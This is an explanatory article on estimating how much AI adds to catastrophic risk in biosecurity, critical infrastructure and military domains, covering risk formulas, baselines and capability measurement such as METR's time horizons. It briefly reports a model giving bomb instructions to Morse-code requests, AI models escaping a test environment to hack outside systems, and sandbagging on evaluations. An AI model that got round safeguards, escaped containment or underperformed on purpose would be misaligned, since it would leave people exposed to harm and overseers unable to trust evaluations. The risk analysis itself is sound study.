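# Assessing AI risk in a high-impact domain when the domain and AI are both changing

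## What is being assessed, and why both parts of it change

A high-impact domain is a field in which a failure or an attack could do damage on a national or global scale. Examples include biosecurity, autonomous weapons, and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. Assessing AI risk in one of these domains means estimating how much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophe there this year, and judging whether that estimate will still hold next year. The second task is harder because both the domain and AI keep changing. Each domain becomes safer or more dangerous for reasons other than AI, such as a new laboratory method, a neglected software update, or a war, and AI systems improve from month to month. Even a correct estimate can therefore be out of date within a year.

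### Why a dangerous capability is not yet a risk

Assessing AI risk requires distinguishing five terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a pathogen, a flaw in a water utility's control software, or a weapon that selects its own targets. A *capability* is something an AI system can do on a task that matters to the domain. *Likelihood* is the chance that a particular harmful event happens within a stated period, and *severity* is how much harm the event would cause. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity.

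The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. An event with a 1% chance per year and a toll of 100,000 deaths has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits on dangerous AI capabilities, uses expected harm as its basic quantity for misuse. A 50% chance per year of 2,000 deaths has the same expected harm, but a health service that could cope with 2,000 deaths might collapse under 100,000, so likelihood and severity are worth stating separately as well.

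Capability affects risk only by changing the likelihood or severity of some event. For capability to increase the risk of misuse, several conditions must hold. Somebody must want to do the harm and have access to the AI system, and the system's safeguards must let the request through. The system must help with the step at which this person would otherwise have failed, the remaining steps must succeed, and the defences must fail. Suppose a model explains a laboratory procedure as well as an expert could. If would-be attackers mostly fail at the practical work that comes afterwards, the explanation changes the likelihood of harm very little.

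Biosecurity experts disagree about how hard it is to make and use a biological weapon. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two camps. The less worried experts hold that building, storing and spreading such a weapon involves many points of failure that alarmed commentators overlook, and they point to the lack of major attacks in recent decades. The more worried experts cite experiments in which researchers built powerful viruses from commercially available inputs with apparent ease. Most of this dispute is about the domain, so two people could agree on every AI model's test scores and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

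Test scores can overstate or understate the risk a system poses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that strong results on a reasoning test do not establish that a system can plan, use tools or carry a task through. Scores can also understate risk, because several moderate abilities may be effective together in a suitable workflow, and a narrow ability can matter a great deal if it acts through a powerful interface. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates capability from *propensity*, a system's tendency to use a capability it has, and warns that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who wrote their requests in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

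### How bad an event has to be

"Catastrophe" needs a definition too, and Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of CNAS offered one in June 2024. Their primer, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), ranks crises by the ability of a state to respond to them:

- An emergency sets off a local response.
- A disaster sets off a regional one.
- A catastrophe calls for the highest levels of state response. The state at first cannot manage its effects, or mismanages them, and the losses of life or economic vitality are large.
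- An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

Drexel and Withers mainly wanted to distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones, because public debate often treats the two terms as synonyms. They regard catastrophic risks as less speculative and nearer in time. Many are variants of dangers that the US government already ranks high, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown.

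The ordering is a stipulation and does not reflect how practitioners talk. The Belfer Center's *Navigating Poly Crisis*, written from the point of view of crisis managers, treats "emergencies", "disasters" and "crises" as broadly interchangeable. But the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) supports the idea behind the scale. It names two core characteristics of the hazards that can grow into global catastrophes: they affect several systems at once, and they bypass the capacity to respond and cope. A scale that depends on coping complicates measurement, because the same outbreak could be a disaster in a country with spare hospital beds and a catastrophe in a country without them, or in the same country ten years later after budget cuts. CNAS adds that AI tools may weaken a state's ability to cope by degrading public information.

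Numerical thresholds avoid that problem, but nobody has agreed on one:

| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), on an "AI catastrophe" | at least dozens of deaths |
| One AI developer's definition of "severe harm", quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) | thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
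| A 2026 survey of AI experts, described by its researchers in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* | more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |

The lowest and highest entries for deaths differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The survey's threshold is far higher than the developer's when measured in deaths, but lower when measured in money. Two assessments that both report a "10% risk of catastrophe" may therefore refer to quite different events.

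### Two quantities that move

With the terms in place, a short formula expresses the problem:

$$R(t) = f(D(t), C(t))$$

Here $t$ is the date of the assessment. $R(t)$ is the risk of catastrophe in the domain at that date, for instance the probability of at least one event above a stated severity in the following twelve months. $D(t)$ is the state of the domain: who might attack or blunder, which weaknesses exist, how good the defences are and how far the damage would spread. $C(t)$ is AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do at that date on the tasks that matter to the domain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers whole systems, including tools and interfaces, and $C$ has the same scope here, because a model with access to a laboratory's ordering software can do things that the model alone cannot.

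The remaining symbol, $f$, stands for the rule that turns the two descriptions into a risk. Nobody can write this rule down in full, so analysts approximate it with risk scenarios, which are sequences of events leading from an actor or a failure to a harm. They then estimate how likely and how damaging each scenario is. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with estimates in this way. The approximation covers only the events that somebody thought to include, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) stress that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks of frontier AI.

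Neither $D$ nor $C$ is a single number, and $D$ combines factors that national security analysts prefer to separate. They commonly write risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat covers the actors and their intentions and capabilities, vulnerability covers weak points in systems and institutions, and consequence is the resulting harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses this product for AI but warns against reading it as a literal equation, because attackers adapt, weak points shift in response to defences, and the consequences of one event affect how the next actor behaves. The same warning applies to $f$, because its two inputs also influence each other.

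The formula gives a more exact version of the opening question. What AI adds to the risk is a difference:

$$A(t) = f(D(t), C(t)) - f(D(t), C_0)$$

$C_0$ is the level of AI in the baseline, which might be no AI at all or the systems on the market in some earlier year. Assessors have to specify which, because the two baselines give different results. The risk that AI adds can also change when AI itself does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody attempts an attack in a given year, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. The yearly risk is then 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it, so AI adds 0.2 percentage points. If political conditions worsen and the chance of an attempt rises to 20%, the same AI adds 0.4 points.

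Real domains change even without AI, and those changes can raise or lower risk. Gene editing, gene sequencing, DNA synthesis and cloud labs (companies that run experiments for remote customers) have expanded what biologists can do, both beneficial and harmful. In 2024 CNAS described these advances as independent of developments in AI. Polio vaccination lowered risk by sharply reducing the population's vulnerability, though the virus survived.

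In the opposite case, the AI changes while the domain stays the same. A developer releases a model that is better at working out why an experiment failed, but the pathogens, laboratories, screening rules and people are the same as before. CNAS singled out this kind of troubleshooting as a concern because it speeds up the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. A person who had the materials but no experienced colleague to consult may now have a better chance of success. The case is somewhat artificial, because the domain stays the same only until people react.

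$D$ and $C$ mostly affect each other. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them sooner, so the software and the opponents have changed by the time the next model arrives. Changes in the domain also affect what AI can do. If a cloud lab starts to take orders through a software interface, an AI system that could previously only describe an experiment can have one done, so its capability in the domain grows even though the model is the same.

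### What the 2024 primer found, and when

Drexel and Withers doubted that anyone could accurately predict the full range of likely AI catastrophes, because so much depends on how people build AI into high-impact domains. They offered four dimensions to examine instead.

*New capabilities* covers dangers from what AI newly makes possible, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly or are latent in a system. *Technical safety challenges* covers faults, such as a system pursuing its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend or expressing more confidence than is warranted. *Integrating AI into complex systems* covers problems among the people and systems around the AI. Operators come to trust it over their own judgement (automation bias), they lose skills they no longer practise, and in tightly coupled systems a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.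 *Conditions of AI development* covers competition between companies and between states, weak safety cultures and underinvestment in safety research.

CNAS's biosecurity report, published two months later, applies the four to a single field. AI might help a non-state group obtain a biological agent, which is a new capability. A model might pass on hazardous information because its safeguards fail, or steer well-meaning researchers towards a promising medicine with unexpected side effects; both are technical faults. Automated laboratories could have the same problems as other complex automated systems, and could make laboratory work easier for non-specialists. Heavy investment may encourage speed over safety.

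Only the first two dimensions describe AI systems themselves, so only they belong to $C$. Integration is where $C$ meets $D$, and the conditions of development determine how fast $C$ changes and how well it has been tested. CNAS expects catastrophes to come most often from a combination of these problems, which is a good reason not to score the four dimensions separately and average the scores.

In their June 2024 primer, Drexel and Withers saw no domain in which deep-learning systems were already changing the risk of catastrophe directly and "to a significant degree", though they allowed for effects that were not obvious. The biosecurity report of that August likewise called AI's effect on biological risk to date marginal. Both are expert judgements, and the primer's summary gives no probability for its own. The primer also described the integration of AI into high-risk domains as largely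 in its early stages, a premise that is now dated. By May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described AI as becoming embedded in domains central to global security, with systems entering biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what a CNAS commentary called the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking into outside systems. That incident was not a catastrophe, but after these changes the primer's 2024 judgement cannot be treated as current.

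The survey with the million-death threshold is more recent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and reports that 272 specialists from 37 countries took part. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel estimated that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

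The two judgements, "not significant" and "at least 10%", measure different things, so they do not form a trend. CNAS judged how much AI had already changed existing risks, while the panel forecast outcomes over five years. The panel's 24 categories are also kinds of AI risk and do not correspond to fields such as biosecurity. It is also unclear what the 18 figures imply together. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%, since $1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$. If they overlapped completely, so that one event counted under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%.

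### Three domains

The method is hard to apply to biosecurity, critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons for different reasons. In biosecurity, the main worry about AI is deliberate misuse, and analysts have little data because there have been only a few attempts, with limited success. Critical infrastructure is attacked constantly, which gives analysts far more data, but a long record of ransomware may be a poor guide to a catastrophic attack. With autonomous weapons and other military AI, states themselves deploy the systems whose failure could start a catastrophe. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) had to work from six hypothetical scenarios in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*.

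## Estimating a domain's risk without AI

To work out how much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophe, an assessor first needs to estimate $f(D(t), C_0)$, the risk in the domain with AI held at its baseline level. Engineers developed many of the methods for this in the nuclear and aerospace industries, where the main worry was equipment failure. The methods carry over to biosecurity, infrastructure and war, but with two large difficulties: attackers react to defences, and catastrophes are too rare to estimate the risk by counting past cases.

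### Three questions about every scenario

In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, defined risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario $s_i$, and the assessor attaches a likelihood $p_i$ and a consequence $x_i$ to it. The risk is then the complete list:

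$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

A list of scenarios keeps likelihood and severity separate, whereas a single figure for expected harm combines them. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, an assessor can calculate the chance of a catastrophe by adding the likelihoods of all those above a chosen severity. The weak point is the first question, because a scenario that nobody thought of is missing from the list and adds nothing to the total.

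It is hard to estimate the likelihood of an accident that has never happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, addressed this problem by breaking the accident into smaller events. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of *fault trees* and *event trees*. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken components and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safety system.

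The same decomposition works for a whole domain. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, use the example of a severe solar storm hitting the electricity grid. Set out in order, the estimate has five steps:

1. *Actors and sources of failure.* Here the source is the storm. A fuller list for the grid would add equipment faults, operators' mistakes, criminals and hostile states.
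2. *Exposure.* How much of the country depends on the equipment that the storm can reach?
3. *Weaknesses.* High-voltage transformers take a long time to manufacture, so a damaged grid may stay down.
4. *Defences.* Operators can install controls that cut the power automatically on warning of a storm, harden the equipment, or stockpile spare transformers.
5. *Consequences.* These depend on how long the outage lasts, and on whether people have food and supplies until the power returns.

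Suppose a severe storm has a 1% chance of arriving in a given year, the automatic shutdown fails in one in five such storms, and the spare transformers run out in half of the storms where the shutdown fails. The yearly chance of a long, widespread blackout is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events, so it would be wrong to use the rate of ordinary transformer shortages as the last one.

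For deliberate attacks, the first step, identifying what could happen, is the hardest, because a list of known enemies and their past methods omits anything nobody has tried. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) therefore starts from the asset, using its basic characteristics to identify the kinds of attack it is susceptible to. It then assesses consequences and vulnerability, and finally estimates how likely an attack is.

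### Attackers who react to defences

National security analysts summarize these steps as threat × vulnerability × consequence. To get a number, an analyst defines threat as the chance of an attempt in a year, vulnerability as the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence as the loss from a success. The product is the expected loss per year.

The US government adopted methods based on multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that these factors are not independent. An intelligent attacker chooses a target after looking at the defences, so threat depends on vulnerability.

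A defender who assumes that an attacker won't change targets can spend money in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year on one of two waterworks, A or B, and a successful attack would do equal damage at either. Attempts succeed 40% of the time at A and 30% at B, so the attacker chooses A. The defender has three units of money, each of which lowers the success rate at one site by 10 percentage points. If the attacker kept targeting A, spending all three units there would be best, because the success rate would fall from 40% to 10%. But the attacker would switch to B and succeed 30% of the time. Spending two units on A and one on B would lower the success rate to 20% at both sites, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching.

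Multiplying averages can even rank two sites in the wrong order. Suppose a port is wide open half the time and secure the other half, and attackers strike it in half of all years. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5, a 25% chance of a successful attack in a given year. But if the attackers can see when the port is open and strike only then, the chance is 50%. A second port with a steady 60% chance of attack and a steady 60% chance that an attack succeeds has a 36% chance of a successful attack. Someone relying on the formula would therefore send guards to the second port, although the first is in more danger.

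SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's alternative, a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. This corrects the waterworks example, but the defender must estimate what the attacker wants and knows. A lone attacker with a grudge against one site, for instance, may not switch targets. The product is still useful as a checklist, and the objection is much weaker for storms and equipment faults, which do not choose their targets.

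### How little a quiet record proves

A domain that has gone 50 years without a catastrophe looks safe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, call it $p$, and that the years are independent. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so long a quiet run would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{50} = 6\%$$

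If a domain has gone 50 years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its annual risk is about 6%, or more precisely 5.8%. Statisticians call the shortcut of dividing three by the number of years the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A risk of 6% a year is high enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not within 12 years. Fifty years without a catastrophe is compatible with that risk, but also with one a thousand times smaller. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

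Even this weak result assumes a constant rate. If a new laboratory technique spread through the field ten years ago and made the previous 40 years unrepresentative, only the ten event-free years since then count, and the bound rises to 26%. With three years of relevant record, the bound is 63%, which is almost uninformative. Every major change in a domain shortens the usable record in this way, so the evidence is thinnest just after the change that prompted the assessment.

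### Base rates, near misses and expert judgement

Assessors can learn more from the past by counting a wider class of events, studying near misses, or asking people who know the field.

A base rate is the frequency of an event in some larger class. Base rates work well for supervolcanoes. No modern human has seen a supereruption, but geologists have identified 47 of them, and Willis and colleagues report a yearly probability of about 0.0067%, or 1 in 15,000. Geologists can also learn from smaller eruptions, because they have no evidence that the largest ones have a fundamentally different mechanism. Base rates are less reliable for human attacks, which can have different causes. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's computers wants a ransom, while a state that plans to black out a country in wartime wants the damage itself, so the frequency of ransom attacks is weak evidence about the risk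 of a wartime blackout. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* adds that a statistical probability implies a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for terrorism.

When a domain has had no catastrophes, analysts can use near misses to estimate its risk. If there have been ten near misses in 50 years, and analysts judge that each had a 1-in-50 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. That is far more informative than "below 6%", but it depends on the analysts' judgement and on the safeguards in place at the time. A fault that an engineer once stopped by hand may spread further after the utility has moved to remote control. A rise in recorded near misses may also only mean that people have started to report them. Governments also learn from disasters that happened elsewhere or were less severe than the worst case. The latest British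 risk register draws on the 2025 voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal, and on the global IT outage of July 2024.

Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements, can produce a figure where no data exist. Willis and colleagues doubt that it helps much with very new or poorly understood risks, and say they would have low confidence in any probability for such risks, whatever its source. They report that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as an obstacle to detailed risk models. When the domain changes, experts' experience comes from the old one, and because catastrophes are rare, nobody can check whose estimates were right. Elicitation is more reliable for the smaller steps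 of a scenario that specialists have observed, such as how often a shutdown fails.

### How two governments treat time

The UK government keeps a classified list of the gravest dangers to the country, called the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external version of it. The current public edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries, up from 89 in 2025 according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* by BCI, a professional body for business continuity.

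According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), assessors estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but the chance of malicious acts such as cyberattacks over only two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Both kinds of risk appear on one chart with the same five bands of likelihood. The chart is easy to misread because the 5–25% band works out at roughly 1% to 6% a year for a flood or a pandemic, but 2.5% to 13% for an attack.

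The assessors assign a likelihood to a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Under an official method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years. Such a scenario gives hospitals and local councils something definite to plan for, but it is less suited to studying catastrophes because the excluded extremes are part of what such a study should cover.

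An assessment can also choose the wrong scenario even when it gets the likelihood right. Earlier editions rated a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country, but the planning scenario was an illness like influenza. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the preparations did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the government answered "how likely?" well but "what can happen?" poorly. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, states in its *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition that it aims to capture a representative range of risks, not every risk, as a basis for planning for consequences that many risks share.

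The government promises updates "at appropriate intervals" rather than on fixed dates, and the last four editions came out in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. An entry can change without any new disaster. For example, the 2026 edition moved the loss of drinking water into the highest class of impact after further analysis, and added a separate entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure.

The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and doesn't give it its own entry among the acute risks. Instead, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI interacts with it. Mengesha and colleagues think this leaves a gap. They report that the underlying assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 years, and argue that such rules filter out uncertain, novel dangers like those from advanced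 AI.

RAND's study works on a much longer timescale. A 2022 US law calls for an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, repeated every ten years. Willis and colleagues covered six hazards (AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes) and asked whether each risk would change in the coming decade. They expected the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets to stay level or fall. They expected the risks from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to rise, because human activity drives them. The risk from AI also seemed to them to be growing, but they could not say by how much with any confidence.

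They traced the pathways by which each of the six hazards could lead to catastrophe, and described the consequences under four headings: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They deliberately did not focus on probabilities, because the evidence for several hazards was too sparse and they thought that ranking such different processes by one number would hide more than it showed. The study makes clear how much is unknown and is useful for finding places to intervene. However, it cannot serve as a baseline to subtract from an estimate of risk with AI, because it rates risks in terms such as "increasing", which cannot be subtracted. The six hazards also overlap. The study counts AI both as a hazard in its own right and as something that amplifies nuclear war, pandemics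 and climate change, so adding the AI risk to the pandemic risk would count some events twice.

### Three worlds to compare with

An assessor can choose from three main baselines. Suppose a new model is about to come out, and with it in use, the yearly risk of catastrophe in some domain will be 1.9%. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Increase to 1.9% |
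|---|---|---|
| Today's domain with no AI | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
| Today's domain with the AI of 2023 | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| Today's world with the AI already in it | 1.8% | 0.1 points |

Quantitative risk models often start from a baseline without AI because only that baseline captures everything AI contributes to the risk. But nobody can observe a world without AI any longer. Recent data on cyberattacks come from attackers and defenders who already use AI, and it is unclear how much older software the baseline should also exclude.

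A fixed date provides a reference point that does not drift and for which records exist. The second row keeps AI at its 2023 level but uses today's domain, so the risk measured in 2023 should not be used in its place. If that risk was 0.9% and a war has since raised the threat, subtracting 0.9% from today's risk gives an increase of 1.0 points, of which 0.3 come from the war, not AI. The estimate also gets harder to defend every year, because people adapt their work to newer tools and the 2023 systems become a poor guide to what they would do without those tools.

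Today's world is the easiest of the three to observe. The British register in effect uses it, since it assesses cyberattacks as they are now, AI included. The drawback is that this baseline already contains the effects of earlier AI systems, so a comparison against it leaves them out. A forecast of human-caused epidemics, or of anything else, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these worlds it describes.

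### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

An AI system's *marginal risk* is the difference in risk between today's world and the same world with that system added. Developers and regulators have good reason to care about it because it isolates what one decision changes. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model, blocking a release makes nobody safer and withholds the model's benefits. A developer can also fairly object if a regulator holds it responsible for risks that existed before the company did.

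The objection concerns what happens when everybody reasons this way in turn. Let each of eight successive releases raise the risk by 10% over the level just before it, with everything else in the domain unchanged. Then

$$R_8 = R_0 \times 1.1^8 \approx 2.1\,R_0$$

and a yearly risk of 1% has become 2.1%. A regulator who stopped any release that raised the risk by more than 20% would have let all eight through. The increments also grow in absolute terms, because each is a tenth of a larger total, and the eighth release adds nearly twice as many percentage points as the first. With several companies each releasing several models a year, eight releases need not take long.

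The arithmetic holds only if each model adds something new. If eight models all help with the same step of the same scenario, they do not each multiply the risk, because an attacker who has one gains little from the rest. But assessing interchangeable models one at a time can miss the risk they add together. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either alone would raise the risk by 10%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, given the other's, yet withdrawing both would remove the whole 10% increase.

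Marginal risk is therefore suited to deciding on a single release, but it cannot show whether total risk has become too high. For that, an assessor also needs a measure of how much risk has risen since a fixed date, and a limit on that rise. Such a limit could be unfair to the developer whose release would exceed it, since that developer may have caused only a small part of the rise, while the companies that caused the rest already have their products on the market.

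## Measuring AI capability while it changes

AI capability, $C(t)$ in the formula above, covers what the best existing system can do, what a particular person or group can obtain, and what they can accomplish with it. A developer's unreleased model may be much more capable than anything a criminal can use, and a criminal with an excellent model may still lack the money or skill to do harm. An assessor will overstate the risk by assuming every attacker can match the best system's test results, but may miss capabilities that are a few months away by testing only public products.

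### The best system, the obtainable system and its user

Outsiders often cannot see the best system. In 2026 METR, an independent AI testing organisation, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the evidence included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that scores on the company's own capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People who used public models to judge the frontier that autumn were looking at older systems.

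The AI capability people can obtain depends partly on how developers release their models. The developer of a *closed* model runs it on its own servers, so it can vet users, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model (the numbers that make up the model), run it on their own hardware and strip out its safeguards. Obtainable capability can therefore fall when a company tightens access to a closed model, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

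The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open model matching it. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its best open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis itself gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points that month. An analyst can convert this gap into a lag by finding when a closed model first scored 46.3. The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If it is six months and a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January, they have until about July before people can run an open model with that capability on their own computers, without safeguards. An average lag can mislead about a single domain, though, because an open model may trail in mathematics but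 have already caught up in biology.

People may be able to accomplish more with AI even without a new model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes, including practice with the model, better tools and workflows, extra computing time per answer, and *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further for a particular purpose. The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks with two such programs and estimated that it could handle tasks 94 minutes long with one and 78 minutes long with the other.

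### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Cost | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | An AI system's success on a fixed set of tasks | Days or weeks per model, once the tasks exist | When a better model appears, or when scores approach the maximum |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can get dangerous output from a system | Scarce specialists' time | When the developer changes the model or its safeguards |
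| Controlled uplift trial | How much better people do with AI than without it | Months, and many participants | Often before publication, as a guide to the newest models |
| Incident reports | What real people did with the systems they could get | Little to collect, but the event has already happened | The event remains a fact, but rates change with attackers and defences |

Benchmarks are fast and easy to repeat, so developers publish results with nearly every new model. But benchmarks test the system alone, and a model may *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform when tested. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one benchmark score may reflect several abilities at once. When it does, a rise in the score doesn't show which of them improved.

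Red-teaming resembles real misuse more closely, because specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Red-teaming reports also rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could find through a web search.

An uplift trial makes that comparison directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary resources such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it:

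$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A value of 5 means that people succeeded five times as often with AI as without it. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show how often people succeeded unaided. Success rates that rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% both give $U = 5$, although the second increase is a hundred times larger in percentage points. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. A small trial can produce this result by chance. When none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning that limits what a record with no incidents can prove.

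Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks and must then show that success at these predicts success at the dangerous ones. Trials are slow as well; the one randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory used models from mid-2025. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. This would save months, as long as the relationship between scores and uplift stays the same and new models still get different scores on the benchmarks.

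Of the four, only incident reports show real attackers using systems available to them, but their coverage is limited. Murray and colleagues find little data on harm directly traceable to AI, and many attackers will not disclose which tools they used. As with near misses, a rise in the count may only reflect better reporting.

For all four kinds, positive findings stay valid longer than negative ones. If a model completed a dangerous task in 2025, at least one system with that ability has existed since. A finding that no model could do the task is reliable only until the next release, yet decisions to release a model usually rest on negative findings.

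### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, the best-known measure of progress in AI capability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

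METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to rate each task's difficulty. It then runs the AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

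$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
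| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The values for the 2025 models come from METR's revised table of January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot to estimate both ends of the range, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated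 the other 26 times.

METR's data support three different rates of growth, depending on where the trend starts:

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
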